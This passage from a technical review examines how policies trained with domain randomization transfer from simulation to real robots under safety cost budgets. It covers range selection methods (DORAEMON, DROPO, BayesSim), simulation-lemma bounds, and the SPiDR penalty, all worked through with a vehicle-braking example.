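Nobody knows in detail what the optimal policy does, so Chen and colleagues compare it with a simpler policy they can analyse. By the averaging argument above, the optimal policy's loss in the real system is at most M times the simpler policy's largest loss.

When the simulators are well separated, the comparison policy eliminates them one at a time. It picks two of the remaining simulators, goes to the state where their predictions for some action differ most, and tries that action many times. Then it discards the simulator that fits the results less well. After at most M − 1 rounds only one simulator remains, and the policy acts optimally for that simulator until the end. It loses reward mainly during the elimination, whose length hardly depends on H.

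Without separation, some candidates may be too similar to tell apart. The comparison policy then assumes that the most rewarding candidate is the real system and follows the best policy for it. It drops that candidate once the observed transitions differ too much from its predictions. If it keeps a wrong candidate for a long time, that candidate's predictions must have been nearly right, so little reward has been lost.

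Two of their counterexamples show where this reasoning fails. In the first, a robot must choose one of M doors, only one of which leads to a reward. The doors lock behind it, and it cannot observe beforehand which door is right, so it guesses wrong with probability 1 − 1/M and loses the reward for the whole run. The diameter assumption rules out such irreversible choices.

The second counterexample concerns rare systems. One action always gives a reward of ½ per step. Another gives 1 in a single simulator out of 4H + 5 and less than ¼ in the rest. Trying the second action once loses at least ¼ in each ordinary simulator and gains at most H/2 in the rare one. This lowers the average reward because there are so many ordinary simulators, so the optimal policy never tries the second action. If the real system is the rare one, the policy loses half the available reward and never gets the data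 that would reveal this. This is correct behaviour for an agent whose prior is μ. The same applies to hazards, since the optimal policy won't test for a rare defect unless μ gives that defect enough weight to make the test worthwhile on average.

### From reward to cost

These theorems are all about reward, and Chen and colleagues set no safety budget. The averaging argument requires that the trained policy is the best on average and that its gap is not negative in any simulator.

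Both facts hold if training simply minimizes average cost. In that case, if some policy stays within B of the lowest achievable cost in every simulator, the trained policy stays within M·B of the lowest achievable cost on the real system.

In a constrained problem, however, the trained policy maximizes reward. If some policy is safe in every simulator, the problem has a solution, but the trained policy may still be unsafe in some of them. The averaged budget d is the only limit on its cost in any one simulator, and by the earlier calculation it caps that cost at M·d.

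Adding a budget also breaks the argument for reward, because a small average gap no longer limits the gap in any one simulator. The natural benchmark becomes the best reward that the real system allows within the budget. A policy can beat this benchmark in simulators where it violates the constraint, which makes the gap there negative. In the version of the braking example where vehicles measure their own brakes, the tenth with the weakest brakes drive at 20 m/s under the averaged constraint, more than 10 m/s above their safe speeds. Their gains would keep the average gap at zero even if every other vehicle drove about 1.2 m/s below its own safe speed.

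The assumptions are also harder to justify for safety than for reward. A robot that breaks in a fall can't get up again, so the diameter of its MDP is infinite and the bounds don't apply. In the elimination phase, with δ = 0.1, the factor 1/δ⁴ alone calls for 10,000 tries of an informative action, multiplied by a constant and logarithms. Over a long enough run, these tries reduce the average reward per step only slightly, but if each carries a small risk of a fall, together they could exceed a fixed safety budget many times over. The comparison policy for similar simulators also starts from the most rewarding candidate, so a vehicle that followed it would first assume the strongest brakes and approach at 12.65 m/s. The trained policy need not behave like this, but the theorems don't rule it out.

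### Alternatives to the plain average

The Bayesian criterion weights each simulator by its probability. Because μ seldom samples simulators close to the real one, *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* instead analyses a worst-case criterion, which selects the policy whose largest gap over all simulators is smallest. This removes the factor M from the averaging argument, because if some policy has a gap of at most B in every simulator, so does the worst-case policy, including in the real one. For linear systems with noisy observations, the resulting gap grows with the square root of H and of a measure of the family's complexity. The proof still requires the real system to be one of the simulators.

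Between the two criteria lie Bayesian methods that give extra weight to bad outcomes. Rigter and colleagues maximize the CVaR of the total return, the average over the worst fraction α of runs. This criterion covers both unfavourable systems and bad luck within a run, and they prove that Chow and colleagues' adversary result carries over to it. In the betting game, this produced the following amounts of money at the end:

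| Goal of the policy | Mean of all games | Mean of the worst fifth | Mean of the worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 59.36 | 17.07 | 0.00 |
| Best worst fifth (α = 0.2) | 46.84 | 20.09 | 0.00 |
| Best worst 3% (α = 0.03) | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.98 |

Protecting the worst fifth of outcomes reduced the mean by about a fifth and left the worst 3% with nothing. Protecting the worst 3% removed almost all the profit. The algorithm also needed 18 to 79 seconds of planning per six-round game, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with run length, so the method is far from handling a robot with dozens of uncertain parameters.

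*Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) applies a risk measure at every step instead of once to the total, and updates the belief as data arrive, so that the plan chosen at the start is still optimal later. This property is called time consistency, and the averaged constraint lacks it. Before a vehicle has tested its brakes, a plan in which the tenth of vehicles with the weakest brakes overshoot meets the budget. Once a vehicle has measured a deceleration of 4.2 m/s², following that plan has an expected cost of 1, and solving the problem again would slow the vehicle to 9.17 m/s. The conflict can be avoided by requiring the expected cost to stay within budget under every belief the policy may reach, which protects each vehicle once it has measured its braking strength.

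*Bayesian Risk-Averse Q-Learning with Streaming Observations* (2023) also uses the step-by-step form, and contrasts it with the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which takes a plain expectation. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a policy's value by drawing new parameters at every step from one fixed belief. This brings back the mixing problem, because the walking robot could again meet high friction just after sliding on low friction. All three papers apply the risk measure to the objective, so a designer who wants a separate safety budget has to add one.

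### Inference inside and outside the range

Now suppose a vehicle taps its brakes before the approach, infers ξ from the measured deceleration, and drives at √(20ξ). If the true value of ξ is 5 m/s², the vehicle infers 5, drives at 10 m/s and stops after exactly 10 metres.

If the true deceleration is 3.5, the prior gives it zero probability, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. Suppose each tap measures the deceleration with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.5, and the measurements average 3.5. The vehicle's average estimate is 4.26 after one tap, 4.04 after ten and 4.005 after a hundred. The estimate approaches 4, the closest value in the range, so the vehicle approaches at 8.94 m/s and stops after 11.43 metres. A driver who averaged the measurements would get 3.5 and choose 8.37 m/s, which is slow enough.

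More data make the error harder to notice from the belief alone. After a hundred taps the belief has a standard deviation of only 0.005, so the brakes appear to be known almost perfectly. Yet the average measurement is ten standard errors below 4, which practically never happens in any of the simulators. The denominator of Bayes' rule, the total probability of the observations, reflects this mismatch, but dividing by it removes it from the belief, so a designer who wants a warning has to record it separately.

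The consequences depend on which policy training produced. Under the averaged constraint, the best policy drives vehicles at 20 m/s when their measured ξ is close to 4, so the vehicle with ξ = 3.5 would take 57 metres to stop. Errors at the other end of the range are harmless. If a vehicle has ξ = 9, the estimate settles on 8, and the vehicle drives at 12.65 m/s and stops after 8.9 metres.

When the simulators leave out a real effect, there may be no single value of ξ to settle on. For example, suppose the vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² after a half-second lag. In a one-second tap it loses 4 m/s, which looks like ξ = 4. With that estimate it approaches at 8.94 m/s and stops after 9.5 metres, just in time. In a two-second tap it loses 12 m/s, which looks like ξ = 6. It then approaches at 10.95 m/s and overshoots by 3 metres. The lag affects the longer test less, but the higher estimate makes the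 vehicle approach too fast to stop in time.

A recurrent network might do better or worse than exact Bayesian inference. It doesn't store a prior that is zero outside the training range, so it could extrapolate to 3.5. But it never trained on histories generated at that value, and no theorem determines how it will respond to them.

Han and Feng come closest to connecting inference with a safety budget. They train a separate network, called an encoder, to summarize N observed transitions as a vector z, and the policy acts on both the state and z. They assume that the policy meets its budget d in the simulators once z is known. On the real system its expected cost is then at most

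$$d + L_c\,\varepsilon(N),$$

where ε(N) is the average error in z after N transitions and L_c limits how fast the cost changes with z. The extra term is largest at the start of deployment, when the policy has seen little. To offset it, their policy begins by acting on the upper part of its predicted cost distribution and becomes less cautious as data accumulate.

The error disappears with more data only if the real system falls within the randomization distribution, which Han and Feng assume. For the vehicle with ξ = 3.5, the estimate stays 0.5 too high after any number of taps. Their experiments went beyond that assumption, testing 64 new environments at several distances from the training conditions. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, their policy had an average cost of 8.86, compared with 35.92 for ordinary domain randomization. Without the early caution, the cost began above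 the limit and fell as observations accumulated. The encoder evidently worked under these shifts, but the bound does not account for this, and all the test environments were simulators.

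## How should the randomization range be chosen?

The range from 4 to 8 gave zero probability to the vehicle's true deceleration of 3.5 m/s², so more measurements could not help. The obvious remedy is to widen the range. If ξ is uniform between 2 and 8, the averaged constraint allows a speed of √52 ≈ 7.21 m/s, at which vehicles with ξ below 2.6 overshoot. If every vehicle must stop without overshooting, the limit is √40 ≈ 6.32 m/s. The vehicle with ξ = 3.5 now stops after 7.4 metres at the higher speed and 5.7 metres at the lower one.

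All the other vehicles slow down too. The new policy is 23% slower than the 9.38 m/s that the averaged constraint allowed on the range 4–8. A range of 3–8 would have allowed 8.37 m/s, at which the vehicle with ξ = 3.5 stops exactly at the line. Lowering the bottom of the range from 3 to 2 reduces the speed by another 14% and gives this vehicle 2.6 metres of margin, which it may not need.

Real robots show the same trade-off. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of ranges for a walking humanoid. The error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with intermediate ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones, while the errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed. The paper calls the intermediate ranges optimal, but it tested only these three sets.

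Very wide ranges can stop a policy from learning at all. In *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) randomized 17 parameters while training a robot arm to push a box with an unknown centre of mass to within 3 cm of a target. All 10 policies trained on the full ranges from the start failed to learn the task.

### Ranges set by hand

The simplest method is to pick an interval for each parameter and sample uniformly from it. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) uses this method, randomizing fewer parameters than an earlier system but with a wider interval for each. In simulation, its policies performed about equally well with and without randomization, so simulated performance alone gave little indication of whether the ranges were good.

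Implementation details can also change μ without changing the range. A floor's static friction must be at least as high as its dynamic friction. The standard code draws the two independently and, if the dynamic value is higher, lowers it to the static value. If both have the same interval, this makes them equal on half of the simulated floors. The bicycle engineers drew the dynamic value first, then drew the static value from the part of the static interval above the dynamic value.

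In *DROPO*, Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022) imitated hand-picking a range by training policies on 10 randomly chosen sets of uniform ranges. On the one-legged Hopper, some of these policies worked well in a target simulator that differed from the training one, and others did not. Trial and error can therefore find a good range, but each trial on hardware risks a fall.

### Widening the range as the policy improves

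In 2019 OpenAI automated the choice of randomization range when training a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. As Tiboni and colleagues describe it, training starts with almost no variation. The algorithm regularly sets one parameter to the edge of its current interval and runs the policy there. If the return exceeds a threshold, the algorithm moves that edge outward. In OpenAI's original work, about half of the training time went into these runs at the edges.

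*ADEPT* (2026) still uses automatic widening to train a robot for dexterous manipulation, moving each range toward a preset limit when the success rate passes a threshold. The designer chooses the limit, so the automation controls only how quickly training reaches it. This gradual increase in difficulty, called a curriculum, can help by itself. Tiboni and colleagues' method, DORAEMON, always outperformed training on the full range from the start, even in tasks where it eventually reached that full range.

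DORAEMON looks for the most varied distribution that the policy can handle:

$$\max_{\pi,\,\mu}\ \mathcal{H}(\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{\xi\sim\mu}[\text{success}] \ge \alpha.$$

The entropy 𝓗 measures how spread out μ is and is highest when μ is uniform over the whole search space. The designer defines success with a yes-or-no rule, such as a final distance under 3 cm. DORAEMON alternates between training the policy on simulators drawn from the current μ and looking for a wider μ nearby that keeps the estimated success rate at α or above. It estimates this rate without extra simulation by reweighting existing runs according to how likely their simulators are under the new μ. If success falls below α, DORAEMON first moves to the nearby distribution with the highest success rate.

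In the pushing task, Tiboni and colleagues got these results:

| Training distribution | Success in simulation | Successes in 30 real runs |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 15.06% | 4 |
| Full ranges from the start | 0.02% | 0 |
| Gaussian moved toward a preset reference range (LSDR) | 37.77% | 14 |
| OpenAI's automatic widening | 30.45% | 8 |
| DORAEMON | 66.57% | 18 |

The gap between 18 and 14 real successes is too small to show which of the top two methods is better, but both did far better than training on the full ranges.

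For safety, the important choice is α. Tiboni and colleagues used α = 0.5 in all their experiments, so up to half of the training runs could fail. They point out that this protects the median return from catastrophic results on impossible parameter settings. That is reasonable for reward, but a safety constraint is meant to limit those catastrophic results.

Suppose that success in the braking example means stopping before the line from 9 m/s, which requires ξ of at least 4.05. If μ is uniform with a fixed upper end of 8, α = 0.9 lets the range extend down to 3.61. With α = 0.5 it extends down to 0.1, but half of the simulated vehicles overshoot and the policy is no safer for the wider range.

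Entropy also depends on how the designer describes a parameter. Maximizing the entropy of the deceleration ξ favours a uniform distribution over ξ, which puts 10% of vehicles between 4 and 8 m/s² below 4.4 m/s². Stopping distance from a given speed is proportional to 1/ξ, and maximizing its entropy instead favours a uniform distribution over stopping distance, which puts 18% of vehicles in the same range below 4.4 m/s².

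### Fitting the distribution to real data

The methods so far never use the real machine, so they find the range that the policy can handle, which may not include that machine. *BayesSim* (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) uses recordings from the real robot. It runs a simulator with many parameter values and trains a model to predict the parameters from the resulting motion. Given the real recordings, the model returns a posterior distribution over ξ, which becomes μ. In the paper's experiments, randomizing over the posterior worked better than over a uniform prior.

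DROPO uses maximum likelihood to fit μ, which it represents by a mean and a spread for each parameter. Someone first records the real machine, for example by guiding the arm by hand. The algorithm draws a set of simulators from the current μ, resets each one to a recorded state and replays the recorded actions. It fits a Gaussian to the resulting next states and computes the probability density of the real next state under it. An optimizer adjusts μ to maximize the total log-density over the recording. Because this needs only one recording, no partially trained policy has to run on the hardware.

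The method needs a probabilistic score because minimizing squared error would shrink μ to a point. The average error over several simulators is never lower than the error of the best one, so the optimizer puts all the weight on the best simulator. In Tiboni and colleagues' tests, the distribution from DROID, an earlier method, shrank in this way.

DROPO also adds a constant ε to the predicted variance to represent sensor noise. If ε is too small, DROPO fits the noise as variation in the parameters and makes μ too wide. If ε is too large, μ shrinks to a point. Tiboni and colleagues call a higher ε conservative because it makes the fit more stable, but it is less conservative for a safety constraint because the policy trains on a narrower range of parameters.

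On 8 seconds of noiseless data from a simulated Hopper, DROPO recovered all four link masses to the gram. On a real arm pushing a box, it used a single 13-second recording, and its policies did consistently better than those from DROID, BayesSim or random uniform ranges. This comparison put BayesSim at a disadvantage, because it assumes that the policy that produced the recording is available, but a person had guided the arm. One version of BayesSim put the box's centre of mass more than 20 cm from its middle, far outside the box.

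### When the fit converges to the real machine

Fickinger and colleagues prove that maximum-likelihood fitting finds the real system as data accumulate, under these assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real system in the family | Some ξ* gives exactly the real dynamics | The real brakes have a lag that the simulator lacks |
| Regularity | Next-state densities are bounded and change continuously with ξ | The simulator has no noise, so it has no density |
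| Compactness | The candidate means and spreads are bounded | Rarely, since designers set bounds |
| Positivity | Every recorded transition has a density of at least some c > 0 under every candidate μ | Gaussian noise, whose density approaches zero in the tails |
| Identifiability | Only a μ concentrated on ξ* reproduces the real transitions at the recorded states and actions | The recording never moves the object whose friction matters |
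| Uniform Lipschitz continuity | The log-likelihood of any transition changes at a limited rate as μ changes | The physics jumps as ξ changes |

Under the first five assumptions, and with independent recorded transitions, the mean of μ converges in probability to ξ* and the spread of μ converges to zero. If the sixth assumption also holds, the convergence is with probability one. For convergence in probability, a weaker condition on the tails can replace positivity, and the transitions need not be independent if the recording process is stable over time.

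This result could turn the constraint on average cost into a bound on the real system's cost. For a smooth cost, the earlier bound was C* ≤ d/w + Lε, where w is the weight that μ puts within distance ε of the real system. As the fit converges, w approaches 1 for every ε > 0, so the bound approaches the budget d. The theorems do not give the amount of data this takes.

Identifiability is easy to violate. In a simulated test, Tiboni and colleagues recorded a box moving mostly away from the robot and used DROPO to infer friction in both directions. The true sideways friction averaged 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, but DROPO estimated a mean of 0.603 and a standard deviation of 0.033. DROPO samples only within two standard deviations of its estimated mean, so its range covered about a sixth of the boxes in the true distribution. The policies still performed nearly as well as those trained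 on the true distribution, presumably because sideways friction mattered little for this push. When identifiability fails, Fickinger and colleagues prove only that the fit approaches the set of distributions that explain the recording equally well, and they cannot bound the size of that set.

Maximum likelihood can also be overconfident when every assumption about the brakes is correct. Suppose an engineer taps the brakes ten times and measures the deceleration each time, with a random error of standard deviation 0.5. The likelihood treats each tap as a separate draw of ξ, so μ has a spread only if the measurements vary more than the error explains. In about 65% of such experiments they don't, and μ becomes a single point at the average measurement. The policy then drives at exactly the limit for that value. The average is equally likely to be too high or too low, so the vehicle overshoots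 in half of these cases, or nearly a third of all experiments.

A posterior works better with the same data. Starting from a broad prior, it has a standard deviation of 0.16 after ten taps, and the averaged constraint leaves a 10% chance of overshooting. Its spread reflects the engineer's uncertainty about this vehicle, whereas the spread of a maximum-likelihood μ reflects apparent variation from tap to tap. With 1,000 taps, the typical overshoot under maximum likelihood is only a few centimetres, but the vehicle still overshoots in about a quarter of experiments. The bound above doesn't apply here because the braking cost isn't smooth, so getting close to the true ξ isn't enough.

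### When no simulator matches the real machine

If the real system is outside the family, the first assumption in the table fails. Identifiability then has no true parameter ξ* to refer to. The fit still converges, but to a different target. Write p* for the real next-state distribution and q_μ for the simulated one averaged over μ. With unlimited data, the average log-likelihood equals a constant minus

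$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,q_\mu(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big],$$

where the average runs over the recorded states and actions. Maximum likelihood therefore settles on the μ whose predictions are closest to reality in KL divergence on the recorded data. This is the standard result for misspecified models. Nothing in it requires the spread of μ to reflect the size of the error.

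A brake lag missing from the simulators widens μ only if the recordings are varied enough to reveal it. For the vehicle with the half-second lag, one-second taps gave an estimated deceleration of 4, and two-second taps gave 6. If every recording has the same length, μ becomes narrow around one of these values, and the vehicle stops in time only if that value is 4. If half of the taps are of each length, no single value fits all the recordings, so μ has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The averaged constraint then allows 8.62 m/s, and the vehicle stops after 9 metres.

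Tiboni and colleagues found both narrow and wide fits in one experiment on Hopper. They set the torso mass 1 kg too low in the training simulator and let the methods adjust only the other three masses. DROPO shifted the means of those three masses and set their standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.8 kg. Its policies performed almost as well as those trained on the correct simulator, even though one of the true masses was just outside the fitted range. DROID returned a single wrong simulator, and its policies did much worse. BayesSim returned standard deviations of about 1.5 kg, and its policies hopped more slowly.

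On the real box, DROPO also returned a narrow distribution. It placed the centre of mass 1.2 cm to one side of the middle, while DROID placed it 2.8 cm to the other side. Both gave standard deviations below 0.1 mm, so at least one was wrong by hundreds of its own standard deviations. Their estimates of the box's mass also differed, at 1.07 and 0.83 kg. DROPO's policy still pushed the box to within about 2 cm of the target, so success at the task doesn't show that the parameters are right.

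Fickinger and colleagues bound the resulting loss of reward. Let Δ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the real and fitted next-state distributions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With rewards between 0 and 1 and H steps, the policy's gap on the real system is at most its gap in the fitted simulator plus 2H²Δ. The paper states the theorem with a factor of 4, but the proof gives 2. For a run of 1,000 steps, the bound is useful only if Δ is below 1/2000. Likelihood fitting doesn't minimize Δ, because it averages over recorded states, while Δ is a maximum over all states, including those that the policy reaches only at full speed. The bound also assumes that the fitted simulator redraws ξ at every step, whereas training usually keeps ξ fixed for the episode.

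### Could constraint violations set the range?

Automatic widening and DORAEMON choose the range using return or success, and BayesSim and DROPO use the fit to recorded motion. None of these methods counts violations of a safety budget. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) comes closer in its aim. It trains several critics, which are networks that estimate future reward, and widens a range when their estimates on target data differ by more than a threshold. For example, an interval of −1 to 1 kg for added body mass grows by 2 kg on each side. The critics' disagreement detects unfamiliar data, which need not be dangerous. For instance, a vehicle with stronger brakes than any in training is unfamiliar but stops easily.

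DORAEMON could account for violations if the designer defined success as staying within the safety budget. The range would then grow until a share 1 − α of runs broke the budget. In the braking example at 9 m/s with α = 0.9, the resulting range would be 3.61 to 8. This range describes what the policy tolerates, so an engineer would still need evidence that the real vehicle lies within it and outside the tenth where the policy overshoots. The definition of success would also need a minimum speed, because a vehicle that stands still never overshoots and would therefore succeed over any range.

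For a safety budget, it makes more sense to measure the machine first and set the range from the remaining uncertainty. If ten brake taps average 3.5 m/s² with the same measurement error, two standard deviations below the average is 3.18 m/s². A worst-case constraint with that lower end allows a speed of 7.98 m/s, compared with 6.32 m/s for the range 2–8, and the vehicle with ξ = 3.5 stops after 9.1 metres. The engineer should also vary the length of the taps, because a lag would make the measured values change with tap length but would stay hidden if every tap had the same length. Handling later brake wear requires adaptation after deployment.

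Even a carefully chosen range can fail if the simulators all err in the same direction. As and colleagues construct an example with two actions in which the more rewarding action meets the budget in every simulator but exceeds it on the real system. The best policy in simulation takes that action for every weighting μ of the simulators, however close they are to reality. The designer therefore has to add harsher simulators or account for the mismatch directly in the cost.

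## What can be guaranteed when the real system lies outside the range?

Engineers randomize a simulator broadly so that the real world falls within the training range, according to *Learning When to Stop* (2026). If the real system falls outside the range, simulated results alone put no limit on its cost. For example, no number of successful stops in simulation can rule out complete brake failure in the real vehicle. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how far the real dynamics can be from the simulated ones. Chen and colleagues and *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* assume that one simulator is exactly right, which is the strongest such assumption, so their theorems don't apply here.

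### Accurate simulators can still lead to a violation

The weaker assumption that every simulator is close to reality doesn't guarantee that a policy stays within its budget. In a counterexample by As and colleagues, all the simulators err in the same direction.

A robot starts in a neutral state and chooses between a bold action and a cautious one. One step later it is either in a productive but hazardous state, where every step earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1, or in an idle state with no reward and no cost. It stays there forever. With γ = 0.9, the total cost of entering the hazardous state is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. If the simulators understate the chance of entering it by 0.1, the expected costs are:

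| Action | Chance of the hazardous state in every simulator | Simulated cost | Real chance | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| Cautious | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

The budget is 5.4. The bold action earns more and exactly meets the budget in simulation, so the trained policy always takes it, and the real cost exceeds the budget by 0.9. Always taking the cautious action is the only safe policy on the real system, because taking the bold action even occasionally raises the real cost above 5.4.

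As and colleagues prove that this can happen for any error ε up to a quarter. The excess cost is 9ε, which shrinks as the simulators improve but never reaches zero, because a policy that maximizes reward tends to use the whole budget. Training with a budget of 4.5 would have produced the cautious action, but to choose that budget the designer would have to know that the error is 0.1.

### A bound on the real cost

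The excess in this example is an instance of a general formula. Suppose a run follows a simulator for its first t steps and the real system afterwards. With t = 0 its expected cost is the real cost C*(π), and as t grows it approaches the simulated cost C(π, ξ). Moving the switch one step later changes a single transition from real to simulated, and adding up all these changes gives the difference between the two costs:

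$$C^*(\pi) - C(\pi,\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p^*}V^*(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p_\xi}V^*(s')\Big].$$

Here p* and p_ξ are the real and simulated next-state distributions, and V*(s) is the expected future cost on the real system from state s. The outer expectation is over the states and actions that the policy reaches in the simulator.

Now suppose that V* changes by at most L for each unit of distance between states. Let D_ξ(s, a) be the dynamics mismatch, measured as the Wasserstein-1 distance between p_ξ and p* at that state and action. Here the values that move are next states, not simulator parameters. Each bracket is then at most L times the mismatch, and averaging over the simulators gives the bound of As and colleagues:

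$$C^*(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C(\pi,\xi)\big] + \gamma L\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_\xi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

For the bold action, the bound equals the real cost. As and colleagues number the neutral, hazardous and idle states 0, 1 and 2, so the hazardous and idle states are 1 apart. Their future costs are 10 and 0, so L = 10. At the first step only, the simulators assign a probability of 0.1 to a state that is 1 away from the correct one, so the extra term is 0.9 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.9. Adding this to the simulated cost of 5.4 gives 6.3, the real cost.

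The mismatch affects the bound only at states and actions that the policy reaches in simulation, so a simulator can be badly wrong about situations the policy avoids. The inequality also holds for each simulator separately, so the most accurate one might give a tighter bound than the average, but nobody knows which one that is.

The weak point is often the factor L, which As and colleagues assume is finite for every policy. In the braking example it is infinite, because the future cost jumps from 0 to 1 when a vehicle approaches slightly too fast. L becomes finite if the cost is instead the number of metres past the line. Near 8.94 m/s, a vehicle with ξ = 4 overshoots by roughly 2.2 metres more for each extra metre per second. Sensor noise can also smooth the jump, but only over the width of the noise, so L stays large when the noise is small.

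### Why small errors add up

Another version of the bound avoids L by measuring the mismatch as a total variation distance, as Fickinger and colleagues did for reward. If the cost per step is at most 1, future costs lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). A total variation mismatch of at most δ at every state and action then gives

$$C^*(\pi) \le C(\pi,\xi) + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is 99. The total cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is almost uninformative even though the simulator is 99% accurate at every step. Such results are called simulation lemmas. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces the original to Kearns and Singh in 2002 and notes the same quadratic dependence on the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ).

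Part of the 99 comes from a loose proof. Lobel (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, obtains a tight bound by tracking how probability errors compound over time. The idea is to run the simulator and the real system side by side so that they move to the same next state with a probability of at least 1 − δ. After t steps they are still together with a probability of at least (1 − δ)ᵗ, and until they separate their costs are equal. The difference in total cost is therefore at most

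$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(1-(1-\delta)^t\big) = \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-\delta))},$$

which is about 50 in this case.

A better proof can't lower that number without further assumptions. If a robot never falls in simulation but has a 1% chance of falling at each real step, and every step after a fall costs 1, its simulated cost is 0 and its real cost is about 50. To keep the real cost below 0.1, the chance of falling must be at most about one in 100,000 per step.

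In physical systems, total variation can also be large when the simulator's error is small. If a noiseless simulator predicts a speed of 8.54 m/s and the real vehicle reaches 8.55 m/s, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, while the Wasserstein distance is 0.01 m/s. If L is small, meaning the policy recovers from small disturbances, the Wasserstein bound can be useful over long runs where the total variation bound is not.

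### SPiDR: charging the policy for mismatch

As and colleagues turn the Wasserstein bound into a training method called SPiDR, short for Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization. The simulated cost and the mismatch term are both discounted sums over the same simulated runs, so a trainer can combine them into one cost per step:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma L \max_{\xi\in\Xi} D_\xi(s,a).$$

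The maximum over the randomization range accounts for the simulator that is most wrong at that state and action. If the average total of this penalized cost is at most d, the bound implies the real cost is at most d too. This safety theorem holds for any randomization distribution μ. In the counterexample, the penalty is 0.9, so the penalized costs are 6.3 for the bold action and 5.4 for the cautious action, and training picks the cautious action.

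As and colleagues give a larger penalty, γL/(1 − γ) times the mismatch. Their bound averages the mismatch over visited states with weights that add up to 1, whereas the cost of a run is a discounted sum whose weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). Summing their penalty over a run therefore counts the factor 1/(1 − γ) twice. The theorem remains true, since a larger penalty is only more cautious, but the penalty can rule out every policy. In the counterexample, their penalty is 9 instead of 0.9, both actions exceed the budget by at least 8, and the problem has no solution. As and colleagues assume that a solution exists, and say that otherwise one has to improve the simulator or learn safely on the real system.

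Neither penalty is computable in practice, because L and the mismatch depend on the real system. SPiDR therefore replaces the penalty with λ·v(s, a), where λ is a number the designer chooses and v measures how much the randomized simulators disagree. Training works as follows:

1. Draw N simulators from μ to run the policy in, and for each of them draw n more for comparison.
2. At each step, let the policy choose an action a in state s. Its own simulator returns the next state, the reward and the cost.
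3. Have the n comparison simulators predict the next state from the same s and a.
4. Compute the variance of these predictions for each coordinate of the state and add the variances up. This is v(s, a).
5. Record the cost as c(s, a) + λ·v(s, a), and continue the run from the next state of the policy's own simulator.
6. Train on the recorded data with any method for constrained problems.

SPiDR differs from ordinary domain randomization only in how it records the cost, so it can still run many simulators in parallel. On a model race car and a four-legged robot, its policies stayed within cost budgets that policies trained with ordinary domain randomization exceeded.

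In the braking example, the penalty lowers the approach speed. With simulation steps of 0.1 seconds, simulators with ξ between 4 and 8 m/s² predict that a braking vehicle loses between 0.4 and 0.8 m/s per step, so v, counting only the speed, is about 0.013 at each braking step. While the vehicle coasts, the predictions are identical and v is zero. A faster approach needs more braking steps, so the total penalty grows with speed, and without discounting it averages about 0.023λ for each metre per second. With λ = 0.4 and the budget of 0.1, the speed falls from 9.38 to 9.02 m/s, and vehicles with ξ below 4.07 still overshoot. With λ = 0.5, the speed falls to 8.66 m/s and no vehicle in the range overshoots.

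The penalty also reverses the effect of adding vehicles with stronger brakes. Under the averaged constraint alone, extending the range to 12 m/s² raised the speed to 9.80 m/s. With λ = 0.4, it lowers the speed to 3.41 m/s, because the wider range quadruples the variance. Easy simulators therefore no longer mask violations in hard ones. But the vehicle becomes very slow because the designer included better brakes, not because of any evidence about the real vehicle.

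### Does disagreement measure mismatch?

The safety theorem covers SPiDR only if λ·v is at least as large as the true penalty. As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α at a given state and action,

$$\max_{\xi\in\Xi} D_\xi(s,a) \;\le\; C_2\,\varepsilon + C_1\,v(s,a) + r_n.$$

Here C₁ and C₂ are constants, apart from a logarithmic dependence on n. The remainder r_n comes from using a finite number of comparison simulators and vanishes as n grows, but C₂ε does not. The quantity ε, which As and colleagues call the irreducible model mismatch, is an assumed upper bound on the KL divergence of the real next-state distribution, and of each simulator's, from the average of the simulators.

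This assumption excludes many systems that a designer would worry about. If the real machine can reach a next state that no simulator produces from the same state and action, the KL divergence is infinite. It is also infinite for noiseless simulators with a continuously varying ξ, because each predicts a single next state while their average spreads over an interval. Adding noise makes ε finite but not necessarily small. In the proof, C₂ is at least 4/3 of the diameter of the state space (the largest distance between any two states). The mismatch cannot exceed that diameter, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.75. Some of the constants also grow with the number of states, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to a robot whose positions and speeds vary continuously.

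A further assumption is that the simulated next states always have some minimum spread. Without it, the variance would be zero whenever the simulators agreed perfectly, however wrong they were. The minimum spread keeps v at or above a fixed positive value, so a large enough λ can cover the leftover terms. The required λ depends on ε, so the designer needs to know the size of the mismatch to set the penalty.

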